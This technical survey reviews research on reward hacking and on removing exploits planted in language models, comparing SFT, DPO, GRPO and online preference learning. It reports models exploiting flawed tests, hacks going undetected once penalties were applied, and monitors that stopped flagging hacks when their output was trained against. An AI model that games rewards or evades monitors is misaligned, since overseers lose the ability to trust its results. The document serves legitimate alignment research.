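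GRAFT doesn't require on-policy data, however. Ward and colleagues also applied it to SFT on Qwen3-32B, using a fixed set of transcripts from other models. Half of the transcripts contained hacks, and the researchers labelled a fifth of those. When the prompt encouraged hacking, the resulting model hacked on none of 99 held-out tasks, compared with about 30% for the untrained model. This result comes from a single training run. Without that prompt, most methods had low hack rates and the results were less clear.

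The researchers chose settings in which penalties lead to undetected hacks, so the experiments show that this can happen but not how often. Their monitors for reinforcement learning were simple rules with deliberate blind spots. *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI* (2026) reports better results with monitors that read a model's internal activations. In that paper, lowering the reward for flagged responses kept hacking near zero in all three random seeds.

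Adding the monitor's output directly to the loss was less reliable. Hacking eventually returned in all three seeds with most of the monitors tested, and in one of the three with the best monitor. By step 720, every monitor used this way failed to flag known hacks at its original threshold, even in runs where the model was not hacking. Directly penalising internal activations can therefore make a monitor ineffective without stopping the hacking.

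Detection can also be poor when another language model is the judge. In *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026), penalties based on Claude 4.5 Haiku's judgements left hack rates of 31.6% and 23.6% on programming problems.

### How sampling finds new exploits

Correcting the reward each time an exploit is found may only lead the policy to different exploits. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) describes retraining a reward model on exploits that a policy had already found. The researchers paired preferred responses with exploiting responses to the same prompts. The new reward model was about as accurate as the old one on test data. When they trained a policy against it, scores on a separate benchmark again rose at first and then fell while the reward kept rising. The exploits in the new run were mostly different from the earlier ones.

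Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, found a similar shift in programming tasks whose tests had three known flaws: when they blocked some of the flaws, models exploited the others. Switching to a correct reward suppressed hacking, but it quickly returned when they restored the flawed reward. While hacking was suppressed, the model could still identify, when asked, what the flawed tests would accept. A low exploit rate under a good reward is therefore weak evidence that the model has lost the ability to exploit a bad one.

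Earlier DPO training might also affect how much a model later exploits a reward. In *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) trained three copies of Qwen3-14B with DPO on UltraFeedback, using $\beta$ values of 0.31, 1.0 and 2.38. They then trained each copy online on grade-school mathematics problems, using the average score from three small reward models as the reward. They measured true performance by the share of exactly correct answers.

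To compare the runs, the researchers divided reward and accuracy by their starting values and subtracted the accuracy ratio from the reward ratio. Their damage score sums this gap over training, counting it only when it is positive. The score rose from 31.1 at the lowest $\beta$ to 43.0 and then 145.8. They conclude that more conservative DPO training leads to more reward hacking later.

The evidence for this is weak. The score measures how far the reward outgrew the accuracy, so it can rise without any loss of accuracy. The gap was negative for most of training, so accuracy had usually grown more than the reward, each relative to its starting value. At the lowest $\beta$, the gap reached about minus three million. The formula would give roughly that value if the first recorded accuracy was zero and a later one was 36%, because it would then divide by a tiny constant. With a starting accuracy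 of zero, almost any correct answer would make the gap negative, which could explain why this run had the lowest damage score.

The design also makes it hard to isolate the effect of DPO. The online stage used a KL-like penalty whose weight increased with $\beta$, so the runs differed in both stages of training. Three results would fall in increasing order by chance one time in six. The proposed mechanism is that a higher $\beta$ makes a model's responses less varied, but the measured variety was nearly identical across the three models, and the proof in the paper's appendix implies that a higher $\beta$ makes responses more varied. This experiment gives developers little reason to choose a lower $\beta$.

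## Is off-policy data the reason DPO failed?

Off-policy data cannot be the whole reason, because SFT also trained on responses the model had not written, and SFT removed most of the exploit in all nine conditions. It could still be part of the reason, because DPO depends on rejected responses and SFT does not use them, so a poor choice of rejected responses could hurt only DPO. In several other studies, DPO reduced an unwanted behaviour with off-policy pairs, but the models in those studies already behaved well some of the time before DPO.

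### What the comparison of methods shows

In the five-method study, SFT removed the exploit without ever sampling it, while GRPO and PPO sampled it constantly and mostly failed to remove it. Sampling an exploit is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for removing it. SFT also does not need examples of the particular fault. He and colleagues fine-tuned their insecure-code model organism on 500 general safety examples written by Claude Opus, and its rate of harmful answers fell from 29.5% to 3.8%.

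However, the failures of GRPO and PPO are weak evidence about how DPO would perform with sampled responses. GRPO learns nothing from a group containing only exploits, but DPO could use each of those samples as a rejected response if someone supplied a correct answer to pair with it. DPO would then have a gradient from the first update, even if the model exploited every time.

GRPO's results also seem to depend on how often the model misbehaves at the start. On the insecure-code organism, GRPO alone cut harmful answers from 29.5% to 0.25%, although the same AI judge supplied both the reward and the final scores. The hint-following organisms began with exploit rates of about 70%, and GRPO cut GPT-OSS-20B's rate to 6.6%. In the five-method study, where the same model started at 98.5% or higher, GRPO lowered the rate by at most half a percentage point. The two studies used different questions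 and measures, so the starting rate may not account for the whole difference. A lower starting rate also doesn't guarantee success. Qwen3-4B's exploit rate rose from 72% to 75%, and its accuracy on questions without hints fell from 46.8% to 25.1%. With one pass of SFT before GRPO, its exploit rate ended at 1.3%.

The five-method study cannot isolate the effect of the data source on DPO. SFT and DPO both used fixed data, so the difference in their results must involve the loss, the rejected responses, the learning rate or a combination of these. DPO and GRPO used responses from different sources, but they also had different losses, and GRPO had to find the correct answers by sampling.

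### When fixed pairs could miss the exploit

Fixed pairs could be to blame if the rejected responses differed from what the model writes. DPO would then lower the probability of text that the model rarely produces, and could leave the model's own version of the exploit unchanged, as in the earlier example with three responses. It might also strengthen the exploit through the squeezing effect. In the small models of the five-method study, the exploit rate was already 100%, so the results would look the same whether DPO had strengthened the exploit or done nothing.

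The researchers did not report the rejected responses, so it is unknown whether they differed from what the organism would have produced. If the researchers reused the wrong answers that had planted the exploit, the pairs contained the exploit almost word for word. With single-letter answers and an exploit rate of 100%, sampling from the organism would have returned the same letter nearly every time. On-policy and off-policy DPO would then have started with identical rejected responses, and off-policy data could not explain the failure. Off-policy data could explain it if the rejected response was a different wrong option, or if the organism wrote out reasoning that the pairs did not reproduce.

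### DPO on pairs from other sources

Off-policy DPO has repaired models in other experiments. In *The Art of (Mis)alignment*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) made safe chatbots unsafe and then compared six ways of making them safe again. Four were forms of SFT, each training a different small set of added parameters. The other two were DPO and Odds Ratio Preference Optimization (ORPO), which adds a preference term to the SFT loss and uses no reference model. The unsafety score was the share of 1,900 harmful requests that a model answered unsafely, as judged by a majority vote of three AI classifiers.

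Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 35% before the six attacks, which raised its score to between 41% and 76%. The main repair used 950 pairs from Safe-RLHF, a public dataset of responses from versions of Alpaca, an older open model, so the damaged model had written none of the responses. DPO restored safety better than any other method after four of the six attacks. The other two attacks used LoRA and QLoRA, two forms of SFT.

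DPO's learning rate in these repairs was about a seventh of SFT's, so a lower learning rate does not by itself make DPO ineffective. But DPO generally lowered Llama's scores on tests of knowledge, mathematics, reading and common sense more than the other methods did. Some of the apparent safety gain could come from that damage, if the model became worse at answering requests of any kind.

Zhang and colleagues also repaired Llama with the same texts they had used to damage it, but with the chosen and rejected labels swapped. This worked better than either of the two public datasets. Because the rejected responses were now the texts the model had learned to imitate, the result supports the idea that matching the model's own behaviour helps. But the pairs also covered the same kinds of request as the attack, and the test used ORPO rather than DPO.

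Gupta and Gupta (2026), in *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery*, found nearly the opposite ranking to the five-method study. They examined a different fault, in which a model ignores a passage in the prompt because it contradicts what the model has memorised. They measured how often the model gave the passage's answer, out of the cases where it gave either that answer or the memorised one. Qwen2.5-1.5B started at 56%. It reached 65% with DPO on 4,500 fixed pairs, 62% with SFT on conflicting passages, and between 56% and 60% with five versions of GRPO.

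On questions like those in its training pairs, DPO raised the rate from 59% to 96%. In the instruction-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, the rate rose from 49% to 98%. The five-method study also used a Llama-3.2-3B model, but DPO barely changed that model's planted exploits. Gupta and Gupta used $\beta = 0.5$, one of the values at which DPO failed in the five-method study.

The ranking of the methods is less certain than DPO's success. DPO had three times as many training examples as SFT and made more passes through them. Four of the five GRPO versions did not directly reward following the passage, so they were not a fair test of on-policy training.

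### Changing the source of the pairs

In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO*, Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025) argue that on-policy data are the key to DPO. They worked on LLaVA-1.5, a model that answers questions about images and sometimes describes things that aren't in them. Each rejected response was the model's own description. The chosen responses were a reference description and the model's description after GPT-4V had corrected it. They either ran DPO directly, with some terms added to the loss, or first used SFT to make the chosen responses more likely. The table shows the share of image descriptions that contained a hallucination on AMBER, a standard benchmark.

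| Training | LLaVA-1.5 7B | LLaVA-1.5 13B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.7% | 31.8% |
| SFT only | 23.2% | 21.4% |
| DPO only | 22.6% | 27.5% |
| SFT, then DPO | 11.6% | 12.8% |

The combination reduced hallucination much more than DPO alone, but the extra step was SFT on correct answers, which also reduced hallucination without DPO. If SFT and DPO had each cut the rate by the same proportion together as they did alone, the final rates would have been about 15% and 18.5%. The measured rates are lower, so SFT seems to have made DPO more effective. The improvement came with slightly less complete descriptions.

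The original model generated the rejected responses whether or not the SFT step was included. The experiment therefore tests whether DPO can learn chosen responses that the model is unlikely to generate, not whether DPO needs examples of the model's mistakes. Yang and colleagues use the same loose definition of on-policy as *P$^2$-DPO*, under which the SFT step made the off-policy chosen responses on-policy.

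Their explanation is a form of margin saturation, in which the gradient shrinks while the chosen response is still too rare to appear in samples. When DPO is used to remove a learned exploit, the correct response may be just as rare, so DPO could have this problem even if every rejected response came from the model. Yang and colleagues also argue that DPO can never learn a chosen response whose probability under the reference model is close to zero, because the KL divergence would become infinite. This claim is too strong, because a language model's softmax gives every response a nonzero probability, which keeps the divergence finite.

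Yang and colleagues also tested models that other groups had trained from the same 7B version of LLaVA. POVID, whose rejected responses were made by inserting errors into correct descriptions, had a hallucination rate of 34.3%, almost the same as the original model's 34.7%. RLAIF-V took both responses in each pair from the model itself and reached 16.2%. These results are consistent with the idea that training against inserted errors does not remove the model's own. But HA-DPO, which also started from the model's own descriptions, had a rate of 35.6%, and the three systems differ in much more than their rejected responses.

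Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared a broader range of data sources in *More is Less*. They used DPO to train six models of 7 to 8 billion parameters to resist harmful requests, with the same 10,000 prompts each time. Pairs made entirely from the model's own outputs produced the safest models. The least safe models came from pairs in which the rejected response was the model's own and the chosen response came from GPT-4o, a larger open model or a person. Pairs drawn from a pool of several models gave results in between.

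The pairs that performed worst each contained a response from the model itself, so they should have done well if DPO failed mainly because its training data lacked the model's own behaviour. When GPT-4o's responses were the chosen ones, the training loss dropped almost to zero within a few steps. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to tell GPT-4o's responses from its own by style, without learning much about safety.

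How the pairs were labelled may explain part of the gap. In the worst conditions, the model's own response was apparently always labelled as the rejected one, even when it was a safe refusal. When both responses came from the model, a reward model picked the better one.

### Changing the loss on the same pairs

When Zhang and colleagues trained models to be unsafe, changing the loss made a large difference even though the pairs stayed the same. That would be surprising if the source of the responses were the main problem. They ran DPO and ORPO on the same 390 pairs, with the same learning rate and number of trainable parameters. The chosen response was an unsafe answer and the rejected response was a refusal. Averaged over four models, the unsafety score rose from 29% to 42% with DPO and to 75% with ORPO. The experiment resembles removing a learned exploit in that the training was meant to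 remove an established behaviour, although here that behaviour was refusing.

The researchers also examined which words the internal layers of Gemma 2, the most resistant model, favoured on one harmful prompt. DPO replaced words of apology with hesitant ones such as "not" and "sure", while ORPO replaced them with words from a harmful answer. DPO had weakened the old response without establishing the new one. ORPO's SFT term probably accounts for much of the difference, though ORPO also has no reference model to constrain it. But SFT alone was not always better than DPO. On Gemma 2, DPO raised the score from 2% to 23%, while none of the four forms of SFT got above 11%.

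A small, informal series of blog posts by one researcher compares several losses on a single model. The first post, *I Trained an AI to Be Sycophantic*, describes fine-tuning Qwen3-8B to agree with users' mistakes, which raised its average sycophancy score from 0.256 to 0.467. DPO then lowered the score to 0.268. The rejected responses were the same texts that had been used to make the model sycophantic, and the sycophantic model was the reference model. The pairs in the five-method study may have been built in the same way, but DPO worked here. The training loss fell to 0.007, so the gradient must have nearly vanished by the end, but by then DPO had already removed most of the added sycophancy.

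The repair was easy to undo. After five training steps on the sycophantic data, the repaired model was more easily swayed by a user's wrong suggestion than the original model was after 50 steps.

*The Best Fix Left the Faintest Trace*, the fourth post, adds results for GRPO and for SimPO, a relative of DPO that has no reference model. SimPO learned from the same fixed pairs as DPO and reached a score of 0.176. GRPO sampled eight responses to each prompt, scored them with a reward model trained on those pairs, and reached 0.169. SimPO did almost as well as GRPO without on-policy sampling, so GRPO's lead over DPO may not be due to on-policy sampling.

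These comparisons depend heavily on tuning. GRPO's score came from its third run, after one run at a lower learning rate changed nothing and a run at another rate gave only a partial repair. A fourth run, with a pass-or-fail reward, ended at 0.312. By the middle of that run, every response in half of the groups was getting the same reward. DPO also did better than GRPO on ordinary factual questions, answering 57.7% correctly against GRPO's 53.1%, though both scored below the original model's 61.6%.

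### How strongly the model preferred the bad response

The clearest difference between the failed cleanups and the successful repairs is how often the model misbehaved at the start. Each row of the table uses its own measure, so only the broad pattern is meaningful.

| Experiment | Source of the rejected responses | Unwanted behaviour before DPO | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-method study, small models | Not reported | 100% | 96–100% |
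| Zhang and colleagues, Llama 3.1 | Other models | 41–76% | Largest reduction of six methods after four of six attacks |
| Gupta and Gupta, Qwen2.5-1.5B | A fixed public dataset | 41% | 4% |
| Yang and colleagues, LLaVA 7B, DPO only | The model itself | 35% | 23% |
| Sycophancy series, Qwen3-8B | The texts that planted the fault | 0.467 | 0.268 |

The starting rate matters because it affects the log-probability gap that DPO has to close. If a question has only two likely answers and the model gives the bad one 76% of the time, the gap is about 1.2 nats, an eighth of the 9.2 nats in the earlier example. The averages in the table are only a rough guide to these gaps, because a model could also average 76% by always giving the bad answer to about three quarters of the questions and never to the rest.

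The starting rate doesn't explain everything either, since DPO had very different effects on three exploits that GPT-OSS-20B used almost every time.

Preventing a fault is easier in this respect, because the starting model still prefers the good response. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* describes a fault that DPO introduced into OLMo 2 7B. The model refused certain harmful requests after SFT, but after DPO it often complied if the prompt also contained a formatting instruction, such as a word limit. On one such prompt, compliance rose from 0% to 95%.

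The DPO dataset had 378,000 pairs, with responses from a pool of 20 models. The researchers used the model's internal activations to find the pairs that most resembled the change in behaviour. In many of these, the chosen response complied with a harmful request and the rejected response refused. They swapped the labels on the top 30,000 pairs and ran DPO again from the SFT checkpoint. The new model gave 78% fewer harmful responses than one trained on the original labels, and was slightly worse at mathematics. Removing the same pairs instead reduced harmful responses by 63%.

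The retrained model started from a checkpoint without the fault, so the result shows that correcting the labels can stop DPO from teaching a bad behaviour, but not that DPO can remove one the model already has. In the original training, DPO on responses from many sources taught OLMo 2 to comply with requests it had almost always refused, so off-policy data do not make DPO ineffective in general.

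### An experiment that would test the claim

To test whether off-policy data caused the failure, researchers could vary only the source of the rejected responses, keeping the exploiting model, the DPO loss and the chosen responses the same. Across runs, the rejected responses would come from another source, from the exploiting model sampled once before training, or from the current model resampled throughout training. They should all give the planted wrong answer, so that only their wording differs. They should also include some reasoning, because single-letter answers would be identical whatever their source.

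The researchers would then repeat the comparison with exploits of different strengths. Existing recipes produce exploit rates of about 72% and 100% in Qwen3-4B, and stopping the planting early could give rates in between. A test of a few hundred questions can't distinguish a rate of 99.9% from one of 99.9999%, but the log-probability gap between the planted and the correct answer would.

| Main cause of DPO's failure | Expected result |
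|---|---|
| The rejected text is not what the model writes | Responses from another source fail, while sampled responses work even on strong exploits |
| The samples go out of date during training | Resampling works, while sampling once works only partly |
| Saturation before a large gap closes | All three sources work on weak exploits and fail on strong ones, especially at a high $\beta$ |
| The updates are too small | All three sources fail at a low learning rate and improve at a higher one |
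| The chosen responses are too unlikely | All three sources fail unless a short SFT stage comes first |

SFT on the same chosen responses would be the baseline. Three sources, three strengths and three random seeds make 27 DPO runs, fewer than the 36 in the earlier sweep of $\beta$ and training length. Testing two learning rates would bring the total to 54. The earlier sweep covered only small models, so the compute required should be manageable.

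As the exploit fades, resampling from the current model will yield fewer examples to use as rejected responses. The researchers could keep the most recent exploit for each question so that every run trains on the same number of pairs. Resampling may also reduce saturation. The exploits that a model still produces late in training are those whose probability has fallen least, so their margins are smaller and their gradients larger than those of older samples. If resampling worked better, the researchers would need a record of the gradient weights to tell whether the newer wording or the larger updates had helped.

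## When does sampling from the current model improve preference learning?

Sampling from the current model tends to improve preference learning when the model can already write responses about as good as those in the available dataset. A weaker model may learn more at first from responses that others wrote. In one study, resampling every five updates on open-ended requests, or every hundred on mathematics, gave nearly all the benefit of resampling at every update.

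Almost all of the evidence below concerns helpfulness, summarisation and mathematics. None of the experiments removed a learned exploit, so they show how sampling from the current model affects DPO in general but only suggest how it would affect the removal of an exploit.

### The 2024 comparisons

In 2024 several groups reported that online methods beat offline ones. Tang and colleagues compared the two at equal KL divergence from the starting model, because both first improve a model and then make it worse as it drifts further away. On four public datasets covering summarisation, helpfulness, harmlessness and general chat, online training generally gave better responses at the same divergence, and its best result was higher on every dataset. Tuning is unlikely to explain the gap, because they pooled many settings for the offline runs and used one fixed set for the online runs.

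This was surprising because both versions started from the same preference judgements. Offline training used the judged pairs directly, while online training used them to fit a preference model, which then labelled the new samples.

Tang and colleagues tested several explanations for the gap between online and offline training. Neither the greater diversity of online data nor the quality of the offline responses could account for it, and it persisted with larger models and with a loss closer to SFT. Offline training improved when the fixed responses came from a model close to the starting one. Models trained offline were better than those trained online at telling which of two responses was preferred, but they wrote worse responses.

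Xu, Fu and colleagues, whose three-response example showed that DPO can favour a response outside its data, also found that PPO outperformed offline DPO. In a third study that year, Tajwar, Singh and colleagues looked separately at on-policy sampling and at losses that lower the probability of rejected responses. According to *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024), they concluded that the two have separate benefits and work best together.

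### What the data must cover

Song and colleagues set out to explain these results with coverage, which they measure as a ratio of probabilities. In their analysis the training responses come from the reference model, and coverage is good if

$$\max_{x,y} \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} \le C$$

for a small $C$. The ratio matters because training barely corrects an error on a response that is rare in the data, while the error does a lot of harm if the trained model produces that response often. If a response makes up one in 10,000 of the training samples and half of the model's output, errors on it count 5,000 times as much in use as in training.

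Global coverage means that the inequality holds for every possible policy, while local coverage requires it only for policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference model. Song and colleagues proved that DPO needs global coverage to guarantee a good policy, but that local coverage is enough for online reinforcement learning with a learned reward model.

Their argument against DPO uses three responses, of which the reference model can produce only the first two. Suppose DPO learns a reward that is 0.01 too low for each of these two. The DPO loss depends only on the difference between their rewards, which is still exactly right. But with $\beta = 0.1$, an error of 0.01 makes both responses about 10% less likely than they should be, and the missing probability has to go to the third response. Because the reference model gives that response zero probability, the KL divergence is infinite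 and the penalised objective is minus infinity. This happens even though the learned reward is nearly perfect on everything in the data, whereas in the earlier example from Xu, Fu and colleagues it could be badly wrong.

Online reinforcement learning avoids this because it computes the KL penalty on responses from the current policy. Leaving the model unchanged would incur no penalty, so a trained policy's gain in reward must be at least as large as its penalty. If the learned reward always lies between $-R'$ and $R'$, the gain is at most $2R'$, so the KL divergence is at most $2R'/\beta$. The data then only have to cover policies within that distance. For both methods, the shortfall from the best policy is at most proportional to $C\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, where $\varepsilon$ is the average squared error of the reward on the training distribution and $C$ depends on the method.

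The separation is less sharp for real language models. Their softmax gives every response a nonzero probability, so the global $C$ is enormous but finite. The local $C$ can be enormous too. With rewards between −1 and 1 and $\beta = 0.1$, the limit on the divergence is 20 nats, but raising one response's probability from $10^{-30}$ to 14% takes only about 9.3. Song and colleagues acknowledge this problem and assume the local $C$ is reasonably small.

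Hybrid Preference Optimization adds only the missing KL penalty to DPO. It trains on fixed pairs with the DPO loss and computes the penalty on fresh samples from the current model, which need no labels. (It shares the abbreviation HyPO with the unrelated method for pessimistic pairs.) On a 2.8-billion-parameter model trained to summarise online posts, the win rate rose from 44.4% with DPO to 50.5%, and the divergence from the reference model fell from 69 to 49 nats. The method still did worse than PPO, so the penalty probably explains only part of the online advantage. That part is also the least likely to help remove a learned exploit, because the reference model is then the exploiting model and staying close to it is undesirable.

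Fresh samples also change which responses DPO updates most. Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, analysed a single DPO update, assuming that responses do not affect one another. Under this assumption, the change in a response's log-probability is proportional to how often the response appears in the data. It also depends on the gap between how often the response truly wins its comparisons and how often the current model implies it should. A response that never appears gets no update, and responses that the current model writes often will appear often in on-policy data. In real models, responses share parameters, so training on one can also change the probability of others. When the researchers trained on a single pair, a response similar in meaning to the chosen one also became more likely.

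### How coverage improves from round to round

Song and colleagues treat coverage as fixed by the starting model. In January 2026, Kim, Yun and colleagues analysed what happens when coverage changes. Their on-policy DPO, a form of iterative DPO, trains each round only on new pairs from the current model. If the first batch is large enough, training moves the model closer to the best policy under the penalised objective. The model's samples then cover that policy's responses better, so a second batch of the same size leaves a smaller error, and the process repeats.

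The proof relies on strong assumptions. It assumes that each response's score is its log-probability under the starting model plus a weighted sum of fixed features, and that some setting of the weights reproduces the target exactly. A real language model doesn't meet the first of these assumptions, because it learns its features during training. The proof also assumes that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, that labels are drawn from the true preference probabilities, and that every batch is larger than a threshold set by the starting model's coverage.

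Let $C$ be this coverage constant, $R$ the largest distance between the starting weights and the target's, and $\varepsilon$ the error that developers will accept. Leaving out constants and minor factors, the total numbers of labelled pairs needed are

$$n_{\text{offline}} \gtrsim \frac{C}{\varepsilon^2}, \qquad n_{\text{on-policy}} \approx \max\left(\frac{R^2}{\varepsilon^2},\; C \log\frac{R}{\varepsilon}\right)$$

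On the hardest problems of this kind, any method that learns only from pairs sampled from the starting model needs at least the offline number of pairs. With $C = 10{,}000$, $R = 9.2$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the formulas give about a million pairs offline and 45,000 on-policy. The omitted constants could be large, so these figures illustrate the scaling but don't predict how many pairs a real training run would need.

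When coverage is poor, offline training needs more samples for every gain in precision, whereas on-policy training needs more mainly in the early rounds. Kim, Yun and colleagues show that, under a slightly stronger assumption, developers can use smaller batches in the middle rounds. They suggest collecting more samples early, while coverage is poor, and again at the end, when precision matters.

On-policy training still needs a first batch of roughly $C$ pairs, because that batch is sampled from the starting model. If that model almost never gives a good response, most samples will be bad. GRPO has the same problem when every sampled response is the exploit.

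The offline minimum applies to fixed pairs from the starting model. If the pairs come from another source, that source's coverage replaces $C$ and may be much better. Kim, Yun and colleagues also analysed a mixture in which half the samples come from the current model and half from a fixed distribution designed to cover the features evenly. In theory, this converges in two rounds, however poor the starting model's coverage. Designing the distribution requires solving an optimisation problem over all possible responses to every prompt, so the method isn't practical for language models as it stands.

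Their experiments isolate the effect of stale samples unusually well. For a summarisation task, they compared five rounds of on-policy DPO with five passes through the data from the first round, so both runs began with the starting model's own responses, labelled by the same reward model. The on-policy run kept improving, while the fixed-data run levelled off early and got worse after the first pass.

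On open-ended requests, off-policy DPO on fixed data achieved about 70% of the on-policy gain. Llama-3-8B-Instruct began with a length-adjusted win rate of 32.0% on AlpacaEval 2.0. Three passes of off-policy DPO raised it to 41.3%, compared with 45.4% after three on-policy rounds.

### How often must the model be resampled?

The most detailed evidence comes from Lanchantin and colleagues, who varied how many updates they made before refreshing the model that generates the responses. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct separately on mathematics and on open-ended requests. For mathematics, a program compared each final answer with the known one, and each DPO pair consisted of a random correct response and a random incorrect one. For open-ended requests, a reward model scored the sampled responses, and each pair consisted of the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring ones.

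The table shows accuracy on two sets of mathematics problems, the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, and the score on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests. GPT-4 judged the AlpacaEval responses, and GPT-4o judged the Arena-Hard responses. A dash means the researchers report no result.

| Training | Math500 | NuminaMath | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 | 33.9 | 27.3 | 27.8 |
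| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 36.4 | 53.2 | 38.2 |
| DPO, refreshed every 100 updates | 58.9 | 39.3 | – | – |
| DPO, refreshed every 10 updates | 57.2 | 39.4 | 81.6 | 43.0 |
| DPO, refreshed every 5 updates | – | – | 78.7 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO, refreshed every update | 58.7 | 39.6 | 83.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 38.8 | 75.2 | 54.3 |

On Math500, offline DPO achieved a little over half of online DPO's gain, and semi-online DPO, which refreshes the sampling model periodically, achieved all of it with a refresh every 100 updates. Open-ended requests needed more frequent refreshes. Refreshing every 10 updates gave 97% of the online gain on AlpacaEval but only about two thirds on Arena-Hard, where refreshing every 5 updates closed nearly all of the remaining gap. Lanchantin and colleagues describe semi-online and online results as similar throughout, but the 7.4-point difference on Arena-Hard at 10 updates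 is larger than the uncertainty they report.

Refreshing the samples only every 100 updates made training on open-ended requests too unstable. That training used only 1,000 prompts, so a full pass took 32 updates, and some samples would have been three passes old. The number of updates between refreshes is therefore a poor guide by itself. Stability probably depends on how far the model has moved since it generated the samples, which also depends on the learning rate and how often training repeats the same prompts.

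At $s = \infty$ the responses come from the starting model, so their wording was already familiar to it. The offline run lacked only responses from later versions of the model, so the gap between the offline and online rows is mostly due to stale samples. In a cleanup that trained on fixed pairs from another source, any mismatch in wording would widen this gap.

Online DPO and GRPO performed about equally well overall, so in these experiments the age of the samples mattered more than the choice between the two losses. Adding an SFT term on the chosen responses, which is meant to keep them from becoming less likely during training, did not help. The researchers attribute this to the chosen responses not having become much less likely.

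Fresh sampling also has drawbacks. On mathematics, the model's uncertainty about its next token fell sharply in every run except the offline one, although the researchers measured it on the generated samples and may have missed a similar fall in the offline run. When outputs vary less, more prompts get only right or only wrong answers, which cannot form a DPO pair.

Keeping the reference model fixed while the policy changed sometimes made mathematics responses become very short. Updating the reference model together with the generating model reduced this risk. Responses to open-ended requests grew longer instead, because the reward model scored longer responses higher. Online training on those requests alone also lowered Math500 accuracy from 47.4% to 35.0%. Frequent sampling improves what the reward measures but can worsen other abilities.

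### When a model's own responses are the worse data

The quality of a model's own samples is limited by how good the model is. *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained three models for two rounds of DPO. Each round used either fixed pairs from UltraFeedback, whose responses come from other models, or pairs sampled from the model being trained. The same preference model labelled both kinds of pairs. The table shows length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0.

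| Training data | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Zephyr-7B | Phi-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.6 | 8.1 | 5.8 |
| Fixed pairs, one round | 27.7 | 20.8 | 6.0 |
| Own samples, one round | 34.0 | 13.7 | 4.2 |
| Fixed pairs, then fixed pairs | 27.8 | 23.8 | 6.4 |
| Fixed pairs, then own samples | 40.6 | 33.3 | 4.9 |
| Own samples, then fixed pairs | 36.4 | 22.2 | 5.7 |
| Own samples, then own samples | 44.5 | 19.2 | 5.6 |

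Llama-3, which had already been through extensive training, gained more from its own samples in every comparison. Zephyr, which had only been through SFT, gained more than twice as much from fixed pairs as from its own samples in the first round, but gained more from its own samples after that. Phi-2, the smallest model, did slightly better with fixed pairs each time, but the differences were at most about two points.

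Sun and colleagues explain the pattern with two stages. In the first, preference injection, the model rarely produces good responses and needs varied examples to learn what the preferences are. In the second, preference fine-tuning, the model can already produce good responses and benefits from high-quality ones.

They trained Zephyr on pairs sampled from Llama-3 to separate these properties from the source of the data. The Llama-3 pairs were off-policy for Zephyr, and were less varied but higher in quality than UltraFeedback. In the first round, these pairs raised the win rate by 5.4 points, about as much as Zephyr's own samples and far less than UltraFeedback's 12.7. After a round on UltraFeedback, they added 8.6 points, compared with 3.0 for more UltraFeedback and 12.5 for Zephyr's own samples. Quality therefore explains much of the second-round difference. Zephyr's own samples still led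 by about 4 points, which could reflect a real benefit of on-policy data.

The paper also gives a rule for choosing between the dataset and the model's own samples. A preference model compares the current model's responses with the dataset's responses to the same prompts, and developers should train on whichever set wins more often. At the start, Llama-3's responses won 62% of these comparisons, Zephyr's 40% and Phi-2's 23%. After one round of training on UltraFeedback, Zephyr's responses won 66%, and training on its own samples then worked better, as the rule predicted. The rule failed once, when Zephyr had trained on its own samples first. Its responses then won 58%, but training on the dataset still helped it more.

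The rule also matched the results for Qwen2.5-1.5B and Pythia-6.9B, which both did better with fixed pairs. The pattern was mostly the same with a different preference loss, except that Llama-3's win rate collapsed to 12.7% when it trained on its own samples after fixed pairs.

If the preference model favours correct answers, a model that exploits on nearly every prompt would lose almost all of these comparisons to a dataset of correct answers. Under the rule, the first round would then use the dataset, much like a short SFT stage before reinforcement learning. But Sun and colleagues always took both responses in a pair from the same source, so they did not test pairing the model's own exploit with a correct answer from elsewhere, which is the pair a cleanup is most likely to use.

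### Does the gain come from the samples or from the judge?

When developers fit a reward model to human judgements and use it to label new samples, they add no new information about what people prefer, because everything in the reward model came from those judgements. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury et al., 2025) formalises this by proving that this two-stage online procedure and offline DPO reach the same policies if the reward model and the policy can represent the same set of rewards and training finds the exact optimum.

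Researchers compared offline and online DPO by training Pythia models to summarise posts, using the same DPO loss, settings and human judgements for both. In online DPO, they sampled 25 summaries per post, ranked them with a reward model, and paired the best with the worst. For the 1.4-billion-parameter model, GPT-4o preferred the model's summaries to human-written ones 49.7% of the time after offline DPO and 56.1% after online DPO. Following offline DPO with a second offline pass raised the rate to 52.2%, while following it with a round of online DPO raised it to 59.3%.

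The samples for the 56.1% result all came from the starting model, before any DPO, so training was offline and the data were on-policy only at the first update. The gain over standard DPO must therefore have come from using the model's own responses, the reward model's ranking of 25 candidates, or both, rather than from resampling as the model changed.

Swamy and colleagues favour the explanation that judging a summary is easier than writing one, so a reward model can learn a simple rule from limited data. Training against that rule then restricts the search to policies that are optimal for some simple rule. Offline DPO has to search among all policies, which takes more data. In support, they found that small reward models were about as good as large ones at picking the best of several summaries, while larger policies wrote clearly better summaries.

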